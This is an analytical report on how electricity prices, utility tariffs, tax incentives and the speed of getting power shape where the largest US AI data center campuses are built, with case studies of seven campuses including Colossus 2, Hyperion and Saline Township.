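A company whose campus opens late loses money in a different way, and the amount depends on what it has already bought. Estimates of what computing capacity earns also vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the AI industry, estimates that a company renting out AI computing can take in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. It says opening a 400-megawatt data center six months early is worth billions. At that rate, the gain would be about $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue, not profit.

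*SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, a later SemiAnalysis article (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), uses a figure of about $12 billion a year and reports prices of up to $50 billion for large amounts of capacity available almost immediately. Landlords earn much less because their tenants own the chips. *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*, a newsletter analysis by Occam Edge, estimates a developer's lease income at about $150 million a month per gigawatt.

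The table applies these figures to a six-month delay at Epoch AI's one-gigawatt campus. The last column shows how many years a 3-cent price gap would take to cost as much as the delay.

| What the company loses in six months | Loss | Years of the 3-cent gap |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord's lease income | $0.9 billion | 4 |
| Profit only, because it has not bought the chips yet ($12 billion in yearly rental income less $8.5 billion in costs) | $1.75 billion | 8 |
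| The cost of chips and buildings that sit idle | $4.0 billion | 19 |
| Rental income on chips it already owns, less the electricity it saves | $5.7 billion | 27 |
| The same, at the highest price for immediate capacity | $24.7 billion | 116 |

The cost of idle chips and the lost income are two ways of measuring the same loss. Adding them would count it twice, because the income would have paid for the chips.

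Chips can sit idle. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, from Ambition Capital, an investor's blog, quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." But a company with many sites can often send its chips to another one, and a company that hasn't yet ordered them can wait and buy a newer model. Some of the lost income is only postponed, since chips that start six months late may last six months longer, although they will probably earn less by then. A large technology company's actual loss is probably between the figures in the second and fourth rows.

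A higher power price, though, adds to costs every year the campus operates, while a delay happens only once. Over the 14 years of a Dominion GS-5 contract, a gap of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour adds up to about $3 billion, or roughly $1.6 billion today if the company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year. A company that lost only its profit during the six-month delay would lose $1.75 billion, so it should be nearly indifferent between cheaper power and an earlier start. Price could then decide between two sites whose opening dates are only a few months apart.

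But a site without a suitable line often takes years longer to get power than a site with one. A two-year delay would lose the same company $7 billion, and no plausible difference between state electricity rates would make up for that.

One computing deal gives these figures some support. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). If the deal covers a gigawatt or less, Anthropic is paying at least 75% more than Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run that capacity. Anthropic is probably paying some of that premium for speed, because SpaceX was due to deliver the capacity within weeks. Some of it may be for flexibility, since either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

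### Tax breaks as another explanation

At least 35 states offer tax incentives aimed at data centers, but Brookings argues that these are unlikely to explain why some states attract many campuses from the largest operators. State incentives come to about 2 percent of construction investment in counties that host only hyperscale data centers, compared with 62 percent in counties with only "colocation" data centers, whose owners lease space to other companies. Brookings concludes that power, land and fiber drive the location of hyperscale sites, and that tax breaks may matter more for colocation.

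The 2 percent figure is rough. Bahar and Wright took the yearly cost of incentives in the ten states that publish it, divided each state's total among the counties in their study, and added up ten years of payments. They compared the result with construction costs of $1,500 per square foot. For Virginia they used $732 million a year, but Brookings reports that the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. However, most of Virginia's money probably goes to the old hubs that the study leaves out, so the calculation may assign too much to the counties it includes. Bahar and Wright call it an accounting benchmark and say it does not estimate how incentives affect companies' decisions.

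The calculation also leaves the chips out of the investment, and they are the main thing a sales-tax exemption covers. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that building a gigawatt costs about $50 billion. If $30 billion of that paid for equipment and a state taxed it at 6 percent, the company would owe $1.8 billion, about as much as the 3-cent price gap would cost it over eight years. It would owe sales tax again each time it replaced the chips.

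Most states exempt this equipment, which is why Epoch AI sets the sales tax in its model to zero. An exemption this common does little to explain why a company picks one state over another, but companies could rule out a state without one early, so the exemption might work as a fifth screen. According to Brookings, Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma are reconsidering their incentives. If one of them repeals its exemption and its share of new campuses falls while the wait for power stays the same, taxes matter more than the 2 percent suggests.

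Brookings receives unrestricted donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its conclusion doesn't obviously favor them, since it gives states a reason to cut the companies' tax breaks.

### Where operators have built and plan to build

Older evidence gives price a larger role. *Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) examines where companies opened data centers in 2018 and 2019. Cloud providers built in a few thinly populated places where land, power and construction were cheaper. For cloud companies, Pan Fang told Rice Business, location is "a question of cost before geography." But the study covers a period before the AI boom, when most utilities could easily connect new customers and companies had good reason to look for the cheapest power. Companies may have become less sensitive to price only because power became scarce, and they could become more sensitive again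 if grid capacity catches up with demand.

*How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (Janosov, 2026) divides the country into 4,348 map cells, only 40 of which contain hyperscale data centers. Janosov looks for other cells that resemble those 40 in climate, terrain, flood risk and distance from transmission lines, substations and large power plants. Good land and weather cannot make up for a poor power supply. From the area of the matching cells, Janosov estimates that the country could host 24 to 78 gigawatts of hyperscale capacity, including what already exists. A second method gives 26 to 106 gigawatts.

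These estimates assume that future campuses will resemble existing ones, so they can't identify a new kind of site, such as a remote gas field. They also account for a cell's distance from the grid but not for whether the lines have spare capacity. The cells are coarse, since each must be roughly 700 square miles to cover the lower 48 states, although the paper puts them at about 10. The map does show clearly that the industry has so far built in very few places.

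*The Contours of the Cloud*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds that colocation data centers follow fiber, electrical infrastructure and cities, while the locations of hyperscale sites are harder to predict. This fits poorly with a simple version of the speed view, in which the largest campuses should follow the grid most closely.

New power plants may also follow data centers. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, compared new generating capacity in US counties before and after their first data center. Counties did not add unusual amounts of capacity beforehand. Estimated additions rose sharply three years after the data center arrived, although the margin of error for that year included zero. Ma concludes that abundant existing power is not the main reason data centers locate where they do.

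The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Ma measured additions to capacity, so a county with a large surplus and no recent construction would look the same as one with no spare power. A county can also import power over a transmission line. Still, if the three-year lag is right, a place without enough power can get it, but the wait is longer than the largest AI data centers take to build.

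*The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses a commercial database of existing and announced projects as of March 2026. By the end of 2030, Texas would have the most data center capacity, followed by Virginia, Georgia, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Utah, Wisconsin, Arizona, Alabama and Indiana.

Those projects have only been announced, and many will never be built. Together with existing data centers, they come to 430 gigawatts, which would use 2,086 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times McKinsey's projection of 606. The database also lacked a power figure for about half the sites, so Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues filled in averages. Developers drop many of their plans once they have to pay for them, as AEP Ohio's shrinking list of projects showed.

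The ranking partly fits the speed view. Georgia is third even though Georgia Power's rate was the highest in E3's figures, and Ohio is fourth despite AEP Ohio's strict tariff. But some developers probably announced their Ohio projects before the tariff took effect, and large states will tend to rank high whatever their terms. A ranking of campuses that have signed power contracts since the new tariffs began would be much better evidence.

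### If power is scarce everywhere

A few months of delay can cost a developer more than years of higher rates, but those who think terms matter have a good reply. AEP Ohio uses its tariff to allocate places in the queue, so a developer that wants an early connection there must first meet the utility's fee, credit and signing rules.

Speed and available power matter most when every utility has more requests than it can serve. SemiAnalysis found that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while little more than one gigawatt had been approved in a year. By June 2026, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) were arguing in *US Grid Constraints* that the grid could not add capacity fast enough for the largest AI companies anywhere in the country, and that those companies would have to build power plants at their own sites.

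Strict terms might even attract serious developers. If fees and deposits clear speculative projects out of the queue, the utility can study the remaining ones sooner and avoid planning upgrades for campuses that nobody will build. A company with plenty of cash might prefer a state with a 12-year contract and a short queue to one with easy terms and hundreds of requests ahead of it. Electricity terms would then influence where campuses go, but in the opposite direction to what the Buckeye Institute predicts.

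A tariff can allocate a utility's existing capacity, but it can't add transmission lines, so even with a strict tariff, everyone still has to wait when the grid is full. If most states adopt similar terms, those terms will affect which developers get power more than which states get data center campuses.

A state that can supply a gigawatt soon has a lot of bargaining power. If it can connect a data center two years earlier than the alternative, a developer would accept a longer contract, a higher minimum bill and the full cost of network upgrades rather than go elsewhere. Its commission can therefore be much stricter than trade groups' warnings suggest. A state whose only advantage is opening a month or two earlier has to be more careful about price.

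### Evidence that would separate the two views

The clearest evidence would come from developers that held two offers for the same campus, one cheaper and one with an earlier date for power. If they nearly always took the earlier date, even at several cents more per kilowatt-hour, the speed view would be right about them. If some turned it down because of the contract length or the collateral, contract terms would matter independently of speed. Utilities and developers know about such choices but rarely publish them.

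In Iowa, the data center developer QTS is paying ITC Midwest $55 million solely to finish a 345-kilovolt line for its one-gigawatt campus four months early, in May 2027, according to Energy Central. Based on Occam Edge's estimate of lease income, the full campus would earn QTS about $600 million in four months, though probably only part of it would be ready by then.

The payment shows that four months were worth at least $55 million to QTS. It doesn't show that speed outweighs price, because a price gap of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost a gigawatt campus about $71 million over the same four months. QTS had also already chosen the Iowa site for other reasons when it paid to speed it up.

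Developers that build their own power plants may be choosing speed over price. E Source cites the data company Cleanview, which counted 46 data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 gigawatts, that plan to bypass the grid because of the cost of delay. If their power costs more than the local utility's, they are paying for speed. But a campus off the grid also avoids the utility's minimum bill and collateral rules, so its developer could be motivated by speed or by the tariff.

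A change in contract terms that leaves the wait for power unchanged would help separate the effects of the two. Dominion's new contract and collateral rules, which take effect in January, may be such a change. A rush to sign this month would show that developers care about the rules, but not that they would leave Virginia to avoid them. To test that, researchers would have to check whether new requests in Virginia fall relative to those in nearby states during 2027, and whether Dominion's connection dates have moved.

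Canceled projects could be just as useful. Bahar and Wright's team has listed 52 data centers that companies announced and then abandoned, as a comparison group for its job estimates. Researchers could find out why each one failed. If most failed for lack of a connection date, available power is the main constraint. If developers had a date for many of them but gave up over the contract, the price or a lost tax break, they care about more than speed.

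## How the largest AI campuses got their power

Developers keep competing offers private, but the dates of permits, utility filings and satellite images for a campus of several hundred megawatts can partly make up for that. If a commission approved a rate a year after a company began clearing land, the approved rate can't have been the reason the company chose the site, although a private draft of it might have been.

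### Seven campuses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks the largest AI sites using satellite images and permits. The summary page, *Data Centers*, covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (the power their computing equipment can draw). Cooling and other overhead bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

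These figures are estimates that the researchers base on visible cooling equipment or the number of chips at a site. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, about 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,037 megawatts could easily have 750 or 1,400.

The table covers four of the five largest sites in operation and four of the five largest by planned size. Saline Township, Michigan, is on neither list, but the table includes it because the state's regulator reviewed its power contracts. Sizes are IT power unless stated otherwise.

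| Campus | Size | Supplier and type of deal | Main public terms | Site fixed | Approval of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW, planned 1,531 | Mostly gas turbines in Mississippi, with some power from TVA | TVA's data center rate, about 10% above the old one; customer pays for its lines | February 2025 | TVA board, August 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW, planned 1,925 | Indiana Michigan Power, tariff | 12 years after the ramp, 80% minimum | February 2024 | Indiana commission, February 2025 |
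| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | AEP Texas delivers; private supply deals | Not public | Before OpenAI's project | No state approval of the supply price |
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio (Meta) | 676 MW | AEP Ohio, plus gas plants nearby | Campus contract not public | 2017 | Ohio's data center tariff came in July 2025 |
| Fairwater, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW, planned 2,263 | We Energies, tariff | Separate rates for very large customers and for plants built for them | 2023 | Wisconsin commission, by September 2026 |
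| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana (Meta) | Under construction, planned 2,064 MW | Entergy Louisiana, special contract and new gas plants | 15 years | December 2024 | Louisiana commission, August 2025 |
| Saline Township, Michigan (OpenAI and Oracle) | 1,400 MW of utility power planned | DTE Energy, special contracts | 19 years, 80% minimum | October 2025 | Michigan commission, December 2025 |

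When the companies chose these seven sites, no regulator had yet approved either the campus's own contract or a new tariff that covered it. The terms could still have decided where the campuses went, because a company negotiates with a utility for months before either files anything and can know the terms long before the commission does. In Louisiana and Michigan, the utility already had a contract when it applied to the commission.

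### Louisiana: plants that outlast the contract

Meta's campus in Richland Parish is the best candidate for a site where the terms offered helped attract the developer, because the power supply it needed did not exist when Meta chose it. In October 2024 Entergy Louisiana, which owns its power plants and has a monopoly in its territory, asked the state's commission to let it build three gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2,260 megawatts, at a cost of around $3.2 billion. Meta announced the campus in December. The commission approved the plants four to one in August 2025, less than ten months after Entergy applied.

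Entergy's contract with Meta's subsidiary lasts 15 years, but gas plants usually run for 30 years or more. If Entergy recovers the plants' $3.2 billion cost in equal yearly amounts over 30 years, $1.6 billion would be left when the contract ends, or $2 billion if it recovers the cost over 40 years. If Meta did not renew, Entergy's other customers would pay this balance and a return on it, unless Entergy found another use for the plants.

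Louisiana's rule that such customers finance all of the new generation doesn't necessarily close this gap, because Meta can pay the plants' full annual cost while its contract lasts and still leave half the investment unpaid at the end.

Entergy's defenders argue that a 15-year-old gas plant is still useful, since a growing utility could use it to replace older ones. They add that Meta would be slow to abandon a campus on which it plans to spend more than $50 billion. These are good arguments in ordinary times, but they are weaker if demand for AI computing falls. Meta would then be most likely to leave, and Entergy would have trouble finding another customer that large because other AI companies would be cutting back too.

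The expanded campus would also need more power than the three plants can supply. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts its new size at 5 gigawatts of IT capacity. With the 20 percent overhead that Epoch AI assumes for the largest cloud companies, the site would need about 6 gigawatts, more than two and a half times the plants' capacity. Goldman (2026), in *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*, reports that Meta quietly bought roughly 1,400 acres next to its original 2,250. Entergy and Meta therefore have to agree on far more generation than the commission approved in 2025, and this time Meta has already committed to the site.

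Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, projects 2,064 megawatts at the site by the end of 2029, about five years after Meta announced the campus. Meta could have spread the load over several smaller sites with spare capacity, so it must have valued a single very large campus enough to wait rather than take the first power available.

Still, the wait doesn't show that the contract terms attracted Meta. A company that wants several gigawatts in one place needs a utility that will build plants for it and a commission that will approve them quickly. Very few utilities could have promised 2,000 megawatts before 2029, and Entergy may simply have offered the earliest date. The offers Meta received from other states would show whether it did, but they are private.

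### Michigan: seven weeks

At the end of October 2025, DTE Energy, the utility for the Detroit area, asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve special contracts for a campus in Saline Township that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The commission approved them seven weeks later, on December 18. Ohio's commission took more than a year to decide on AEP Ohio's tariff.

Michigan moved fast because state law lets the commission approve a contract without a contested hearing if the contract doesn't raise other customers' costs. In a contested hearing, opponents can question witnesses and see evidence. The commission found that this contract met the test, and attached conditions. Attorney General Dana Nessel, who represents the public in utility cases, asked the commission to reconsider, partly because it had judged whether other customers' costs would rise without letting anyone challenge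 DTE's evidence. DTE had also blacked out much of the contracts in the public copies.

The known terms are strict. The contract lasts 19 years, longer than Ohio's or Virginia's, and has an 80 percent minimum. The deal includes a large investment in batteries, which let DTE serve the campus without waiting for a new power plant. According to the Edison Electric Institute's September 2026 list of large projects, DTE estimates that existing customers will gain $300 million a year once the campus reaches full power, and it intends to forgo rate increases for two years after its current rate case.

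The commission relied on the claim that other customers will not pay more, but outsiders cannot check it without the price and the cost of service, which DTE has kept private. Nessel's side can make this objection without showing that the $300 million is wrong. DTE could correctly reply that the commission's staff saw the full contracts, but the staff still have to work with DTE's own estimate of what the campus costs to serve. Martin and Peskoe's review of special contracts found that regulators often do little to test such estimates.

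DTE negotiated this contract before it had a tariff for customers of this size. As of September 2026, its request to the commission for new large-load terms in its main industrial rate was pending. Two other Michigan utilities, Consumers Energy and Indiana Michigan Power, already had approved tariffs. DTE has also announced a differently structured deal with Google in Van Buren Township, which brings 2,700 megawatts of new resources to the grid for a 1,000-megawatt campus.

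A developer comparing utilities in Michigan could therefore read the terms of two but had to negotiate privately with DTE. The OpenAI campus went to DTE's territory, which is weak evidence that special contracts attract developers. The evidence is weak because Consumers Energy has also announced a customer of up to 1,000 megawatts, and DTE may have been able to connect the campus sooner.

Michigan's case also shows that terms and speed are hard to separate. Approval in seven weeks is a favorable term because it saves the developer time and spares it a year of uncertainty. A state that can approve a contract quickly may win a campus without offering a lower price.

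### Wisconsin and Indiana: the site came first

Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, occupies part of the land the state had set aside for Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer that built only a small part of the factory complex it promised. The regional transmission owner, American Transmission Company, had already built high-voltage lines and a substation for the factory. Microsoft began buying land there in 2023. *Mount Pleasant*, Lockwood's research notes on the site, puts the company's purchases in the area at 1,900 acres and records a 250-megawatt solar agreement.

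We Energies, the local utility, proposed its rates for very large customers in March 2025, when Microsoft had owned land in Mount Pleasant for about two years. According to the Edison Electric Institute, the state's commission had approved two tariffs by September 2026. The Very Large Customer tariff sets the terms of service, and the Bespoke Resources tariff covers power plants that We Energies builds for a particular customer.

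A rule like this depends on deciding which plants We Energies is building for the data center. The institute lists as much as 2,600 megawatts for Mount Pleasant, "supporting the data center and additional load" in southeastern Wisconsin. If a new gas plant serves both Microsoft and a growing suburb, the commission has to divide its cost, and any cost it leaves out of the bespoke tariff goes into ordinary rates. We Energies has a reason to describe a plant as useful to everyone, because other customers then share the risk that Microsoft leaves. Microsoft does too, because its bill is then smaller.

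The tariff also covers a 1,300-megawatt campus in Port Washington for OpenAI and Oracle, whose developer, Vantage Data Centers, will put $175 million into regional infrastructure. The terms We Energies wrote for two campuses are becoming a model for other utilities in Wisconsin. Madison Gas and Electric has since proposed the same pair of tariffs, and two other utilities in the state have filed their own versions.

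Mount Pleasant should soon provide better evidence of whether the new rates affect where Microsoft builds. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the site had 369 megawatts of IT power in July 2026 and will have 2,263 by the second quarter of 2028. About five-sixths of that capacity has yet to open, so most of it will come after the new rates. The terms will have mattered if Microsoft slows building in Wisconsin but not in other states, and We Energies can still deliver power on time. They probably won't have mattered if Microsoft keeps to the schedule.

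According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, Amazon began clearing land in New Carlisle, Indiana, in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025. The state's utility commission approved Indiana Michigan Power's new terms for large customers in February 2025, after a settlement that Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed. The terms require 12-year contracts after a ramp of up to five years, with an 80 percent minimum. Amazon was thus already building in New Carlisle while it negotiated the terms for buying power there.

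Amazon's campus grew from 398 megawatts in June 2025 to 1,037 in October 2026, and Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings to bring it to 1,925 by early 2028. The evidence for that expansion includes a permit application from May 2026. Amazon chose to add these nearly 900 megawatts after agreeing to a contract four years longer than Ohio's, with a slightly lower minimum. This counts against the prediction that developers leave strict states, although a company that has already spent tens of billions of dollars at a site is much less free to leave than one that hasn't started building.

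### Memphis: power before terms

SpaceXAI, called xAI until SpaceX bought it this year, runs two large campuses around Memphis. At both, the chips were running before the company had settled its power arrangements.

xAI started work on its first campus, Colossus 1, in April 2024 by refitting a closed Electrolux appliance factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that it had 139 megawatts of IT power by September 2. TVA's board approved grid power for the site in November. According to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024), the contract was with Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility and TVA's largest power customer, and xAI had to be ready to cut its demand when the grid was strained.

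Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, told reporters, "We have an obligation to serve, so our answer will always be yes," but added that TVA could set conditions on when and how. The company was in a hurry, so the campus drew on gas turbines while it waited for substations, which it connected one at a time. Epoch AI's satellite images show the second substation nearly connected in March 2025 and the third connected by February 2026. The local permit for the turbines dates from July 2025, almost a year after the first chips came on.

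For its second campus, the company relied far less on the utilities. Doug McGowen, the head of the Memphis utility, said in August 2025 that it would provide little power, if any, and that TVA might not provide much either (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*). The company put gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its Tennessee buildings. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* explains that it did this to power the site quickly, possibly because it expected faster approval in Mississippi.

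Colossus 2 then grew faster than the campus in Indiana, which relied on the utility:

| | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | February 2025 | February 2024 |
| First large block of chips running | 239 MW, October 2025 | 398 MW, June 2025 |
| About 900 MW running | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| Time from clearing to about 900 MW | Less than 16 months | More than 25 months |

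The gap of about ten months probably overstates how much time the turbines saved, because Colossus 2 started beside an existing building, while Amazon started with farmland. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction in Indiana to September 2024. If that is right, New Carlisle took about 18 months, only three months longer than Colossus 2. Epoch AI also infers many opening dates from finished roofs and cooling equipment, so each of those dates could be wrong by some months.

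xAI's speed led to a lawsuit in April 2026, when the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running the Southaven turbines without permits. According to the data company Cleanview, the plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, Mississippi's environmental regulator confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked the court for an emergency shutdown, xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. Scientific American reports that the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

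SpaceXAI then agreed with the Mississippi regulator to remove all of the mobile turbines by July 2027 and replace them with permanent plants, according to Benzinga's *SpaceXAI Agrees To Pull Temporary Turbines Near Memphis* (2026). The permanent plants would have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts.

Memphis is the clearest example of a company choosing power that it could get soon. SpaceXAI had a regional supplier that is legally bound to serve it and has low industrial rates by national standards, but it chose to build its own supply because that was faster. The company put its first campus in Memphis partly because an empty factory was available, and it put the second close to the first, so neither decision shows much about how it would have compared Memphis with a distant state.

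### TVA's new rate

TVA began publicly discussing special terms for data centers only after the Memphis campuses were running. Colossus 2 had been operating since October 2025. In early February 2026, TVA's chief executive said the board would consider "electric rate fairness" so that data centers would not push up other customers' bills, Axios reported.

TVA's board adopted a new rate for data centers on August 20, and it took effect on October 1. TVA had previously put data centers in the same class as manufacturers. They now have their own class, which raises their costs by about 10 percent, phased in over three years for existing customers, according to Techstrong IT and Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026). Facilities above 5 megawatts pay an additional charge for the generating capacity they commit to use. The charge works like a minimum-take clause,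 but its threshold is far below Ohio's 25 megawatts. Data centers that need more than 100 megawatts must fit their schedule to TVA's available plants and planned expansion, and TVA expects them to pay for the lines that serve them.

Most of the pressure on TVA comes from Shelby County, which contains Memphis. Data centers there account for at least 1,000 megawatts, compared with less than 25 in Nashville's county, Nashville Scene reports. TVA estimates in its latest long-term plan that the region will need 11 to 32 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2040. TVA has 4,120 megawatts under construction and is evaluating another 3,000.

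A 10 percent increase is too small to change where a frontier campus is built. Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center includes an electricity bill of about $590 million a year, so the increase would come to about $59 million, or 0.7 percent of the yearly cost of owning and running the site. TVA's power is probably cheaper than the model assumes, which would make the increase smaller. A 10 percent increase could matter to small data centers that compete on price, which are the customers most able to go elsewhere.

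It is harder to tell whether the new rate protects households. Knowles (2026), in *TVA creates new data center rate to protect North Alabama consumers*, presents it as protecting ordinary customers, as TVA does. Eggers (2026), in *Will utility bills rise from data centers?*, points out that TVA did not show its calculations. TVA's finance chief says the rate reflects the cost of serving data centers. A state commission would have required a private utility to prove that in a rate case, where consumer advocates could question it.

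Shortly after it created the rate, TVA agreed to supply SpaceXAI directly instead of through the city's utility. The company had asked for 100 megawatts for two Memphis facilities on a campus that Hardiman's *SpaceXAI asks for more power* describes as stretching from Memphis to Southaven. SpaceXAI will pay the data center rate and the cost of its own connection. The unexplained approval of a load above 100 megawatts at the August meeting may concern this request or the new procedure for large customers. A hundred megawatts is about 8 percent of the IT power at Colossus 2, so TVA's terms apply to only a small part of what the campus uses.

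*TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026) reported in November that TVA had made a deal under the new terms less than two months after they took effect. The higher rate evidently did not drive this customer away. But a deal of that size takes many months to negotiate, so the customer had probably chosen TVA's territory while the old rate still applied, perhaps knowing that a new one was coming. A better test will be how many new requests TVA receives in 2027 compared with neighboring utilities.

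### Counting the seven

A campus counts as a case where price or contract terms influenced the choice of site if there is some sign that the company could have connected at about the same time elsewhere and chose this place for those terms. It counts as a case where speed influenced the choice if there are signs that the company went where it could already get power or a connection.

| Reading of the record | Campuses | Number |
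|---|---|---|
| Terms steered the site | None | 0 |
| Power was available soonest | Memphis, Abilene, New Albany, Mount Pleasant | 4 |
| Impossible to judge | Richland Parish, Saline Township, New Carlisle | 3 |

The evidence that companies chose sites for fast access to power is strongest in Memphis. In Abilene, the energy company Lancium had planned a large campus and arranged its grid connection before OpenAI and Oracle arrived, so they took over its place in the connection queue. AEP Texas only delivers the power there. The buyer and its suppliers set the supply price privately, and a low price may have helped attract the companies.

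Meta began building an ordinary data center in New Albany in 2017 and converted it to AI in early 2025. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the conversion was to raise the site's power from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026, though Epoch AI's late-November figure for its IT power is 676 megawatts. AEP Ohio was not accepting new data centers around Columbus when Meta converted the site, so a site that already had a connection was worth much more than an empty one. Meta added gas plants to expand the site. Ohio's strict tariff came too late to influence the choice of site and has not stopped the expansion.

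The lines that American Transmission Company had built for Foxconn were an obvious attraction of the Mount Pleasant site. So were cheap cleared land, a local government that badly wanted a replacement for Foxconn, and Wisconsin's tax exemption for data centers. The site fits the speed view, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much the lines influenced the company's choice.

The four-to-zero count overstates the support for the speed view, because speed is easier to detect than a discount in a confidential contract. Evidence of speed includes turbines in a satellite image or a substation that a utility built for someone else. If contract terms had steered Meta to Louisiana, the public record would look much as it does now.

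The seven campuses also make a poor test of tariffs, because most of the companies chose their sites before the tariffs existed. They chose four of the seven sites in 2024 or earlier, and the Abilene site was ready before the recent large-load terms. All seven campuses serve very rich companies, which care least about collateral and price. A developer that walked away from a strict tariff because it couldn't post half a billion dollars in collateral would not appear in a list of the largest campuses.

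Newer campuses would make a better sample, and one in Hawesville, Kentucky, already has a public regulatory file. The developer TeraWulf is building there on the site of an aluminum smelter that closed in 2022, and in July 2026 it announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic. According to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, the smelter's transmission lines will serve the campus, and TeraWulf will pay for all necessary upgrades. The local power supplier, Big Rivers, had lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter closed, so it had a strong reason to want a new customer for the unused line. TeraWulf had a tenant and was building before the commission had approved the power agreement. TeraWulf, too, appears to have chosen its site for the existing transmission lines, which suggests that old industrial sites may be among the few places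 where a large customer clearly helps pay for the existing grid.

### What the secrecy hides

Utilities publish the benefits of these contracts more readily than the prices. The Edison Electric Institute's list gives several estimates of what other customers will save. Dividing each one by the size of the customer and the number of years makes them easier to compare:

| Utility and customer | Estimate of savings | Savings per gigawatt per year |
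|---|---|---|
| DTE, Saline Township | $300 million a year, 1.4 GW | $214 million |
| AES Indiana, Google | $770 million over 15 years, 0.39 GW | $132 million |
| Duke Energy, typical data center | Almost $1 billion over 15 years, 1 GW | About $65 million |
| Entergy Louisiana, Meta | $2.65 billion over 20 years, 5 GW | $27 million |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest. Some of the spread has ordinary explanations. DTE's number describes the campus at full power, while the others include the early years. Entergy's may cover only the first phase of Meta's campus, and at 2 gigawatts it would be about $66 million. Utilities also differ in how much spare capacity they have. But they don't publish their calculations, so an outsider can't tell a real difference in costs from a generous assumption.

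Entergy's estimate also covers 20 years, but the contract that the commission reviewed in 2025 runs for 15. Unless Meta has since agreed to stay longer, the last five years of the estimate depend on it staying when it would be free to leave.

*In the Dark*, a report by the consultancy Synapse Energy Economics on Entergy's individually negotiated contracts in Mississippi, raises "serious concerns about the assumptions" behind the utility's projected savings. It recommends basing each contract on standard terms, including a minimum length, formulas for the minimum charge and exit fee, and reporting rules. Earthjustice, which published the report, is one of the groups suing over the Southaven turbines, so it is not a neutral party. But the recommendations are close to what Ohio and Virginia already require, and they would let Mississippi households see the same information as households in Ohio.

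For the three campuses that the record can't settle, a few facts would be enough:

- the date when the company first asked the utility for power, and the connection date the utility offered
- the dates and prices that other utilities offered for the same project
- the contract's length, minimum share, collateral and price
- what the utility spent on plants and lines for the campus, and how much of that the customer paid in advance

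Commissions hold most of this information in unredacted filings, and they could release it two or three years after a campus opens, when it would be of little use to a competitor. Offers from other utilities are harder to get because only the company has all of them. Texas requires large customers to disclose whether they have applied to other utilities in the state. A commission elsewhere could require a similar disclosure, covering applications in other states, as a condition of approving a special contract.

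For Richland Parish, the most useful evidence would be the connection dates that utilities in other states offered Meta in 2024. If Entergy's date was the earliest for 2 gigawatts, Meta went to Louisiana for speed. If another utility offered the same date but required a longer contract or a higher minimum charge, Meta chose Louisiana for its terms, and the state's customers took on the risk that the plants would not be paid off to win the campus. For New Carlisle, it would be enough to know whether Indiana Michigan Power had spare capacity in early 2024 that its neighbors lacked. In Saline Township, the contract price and DTE's cost of service would also show whether the Michigan commission was right to skip the hearing.

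## On-site power and federal rules as ways around state terms

Michigan's commission could attach conditions to the Saline Township contracts only because OpenAI and Oracle needed DTE's power. Developers that generate their own electricity may never need such a contract, and those whose connections depend on federal rules may care less about which state they build in. If either arrangement became common, the difference between Ohio's terms and Louisiana's would matter much less.

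### Three kinds of on-site power

A fully separate campus has no connection to the grid. Its owner builds gas turbines or engines, with enough spares to keep the chips running when a few fail. A campus with grid backup generates most of its own power and keeps a utility connection for breakdowns and maintenance. A co-located campus sits next to an existing power plant and takes some of the plant's output before it reaches the grid.

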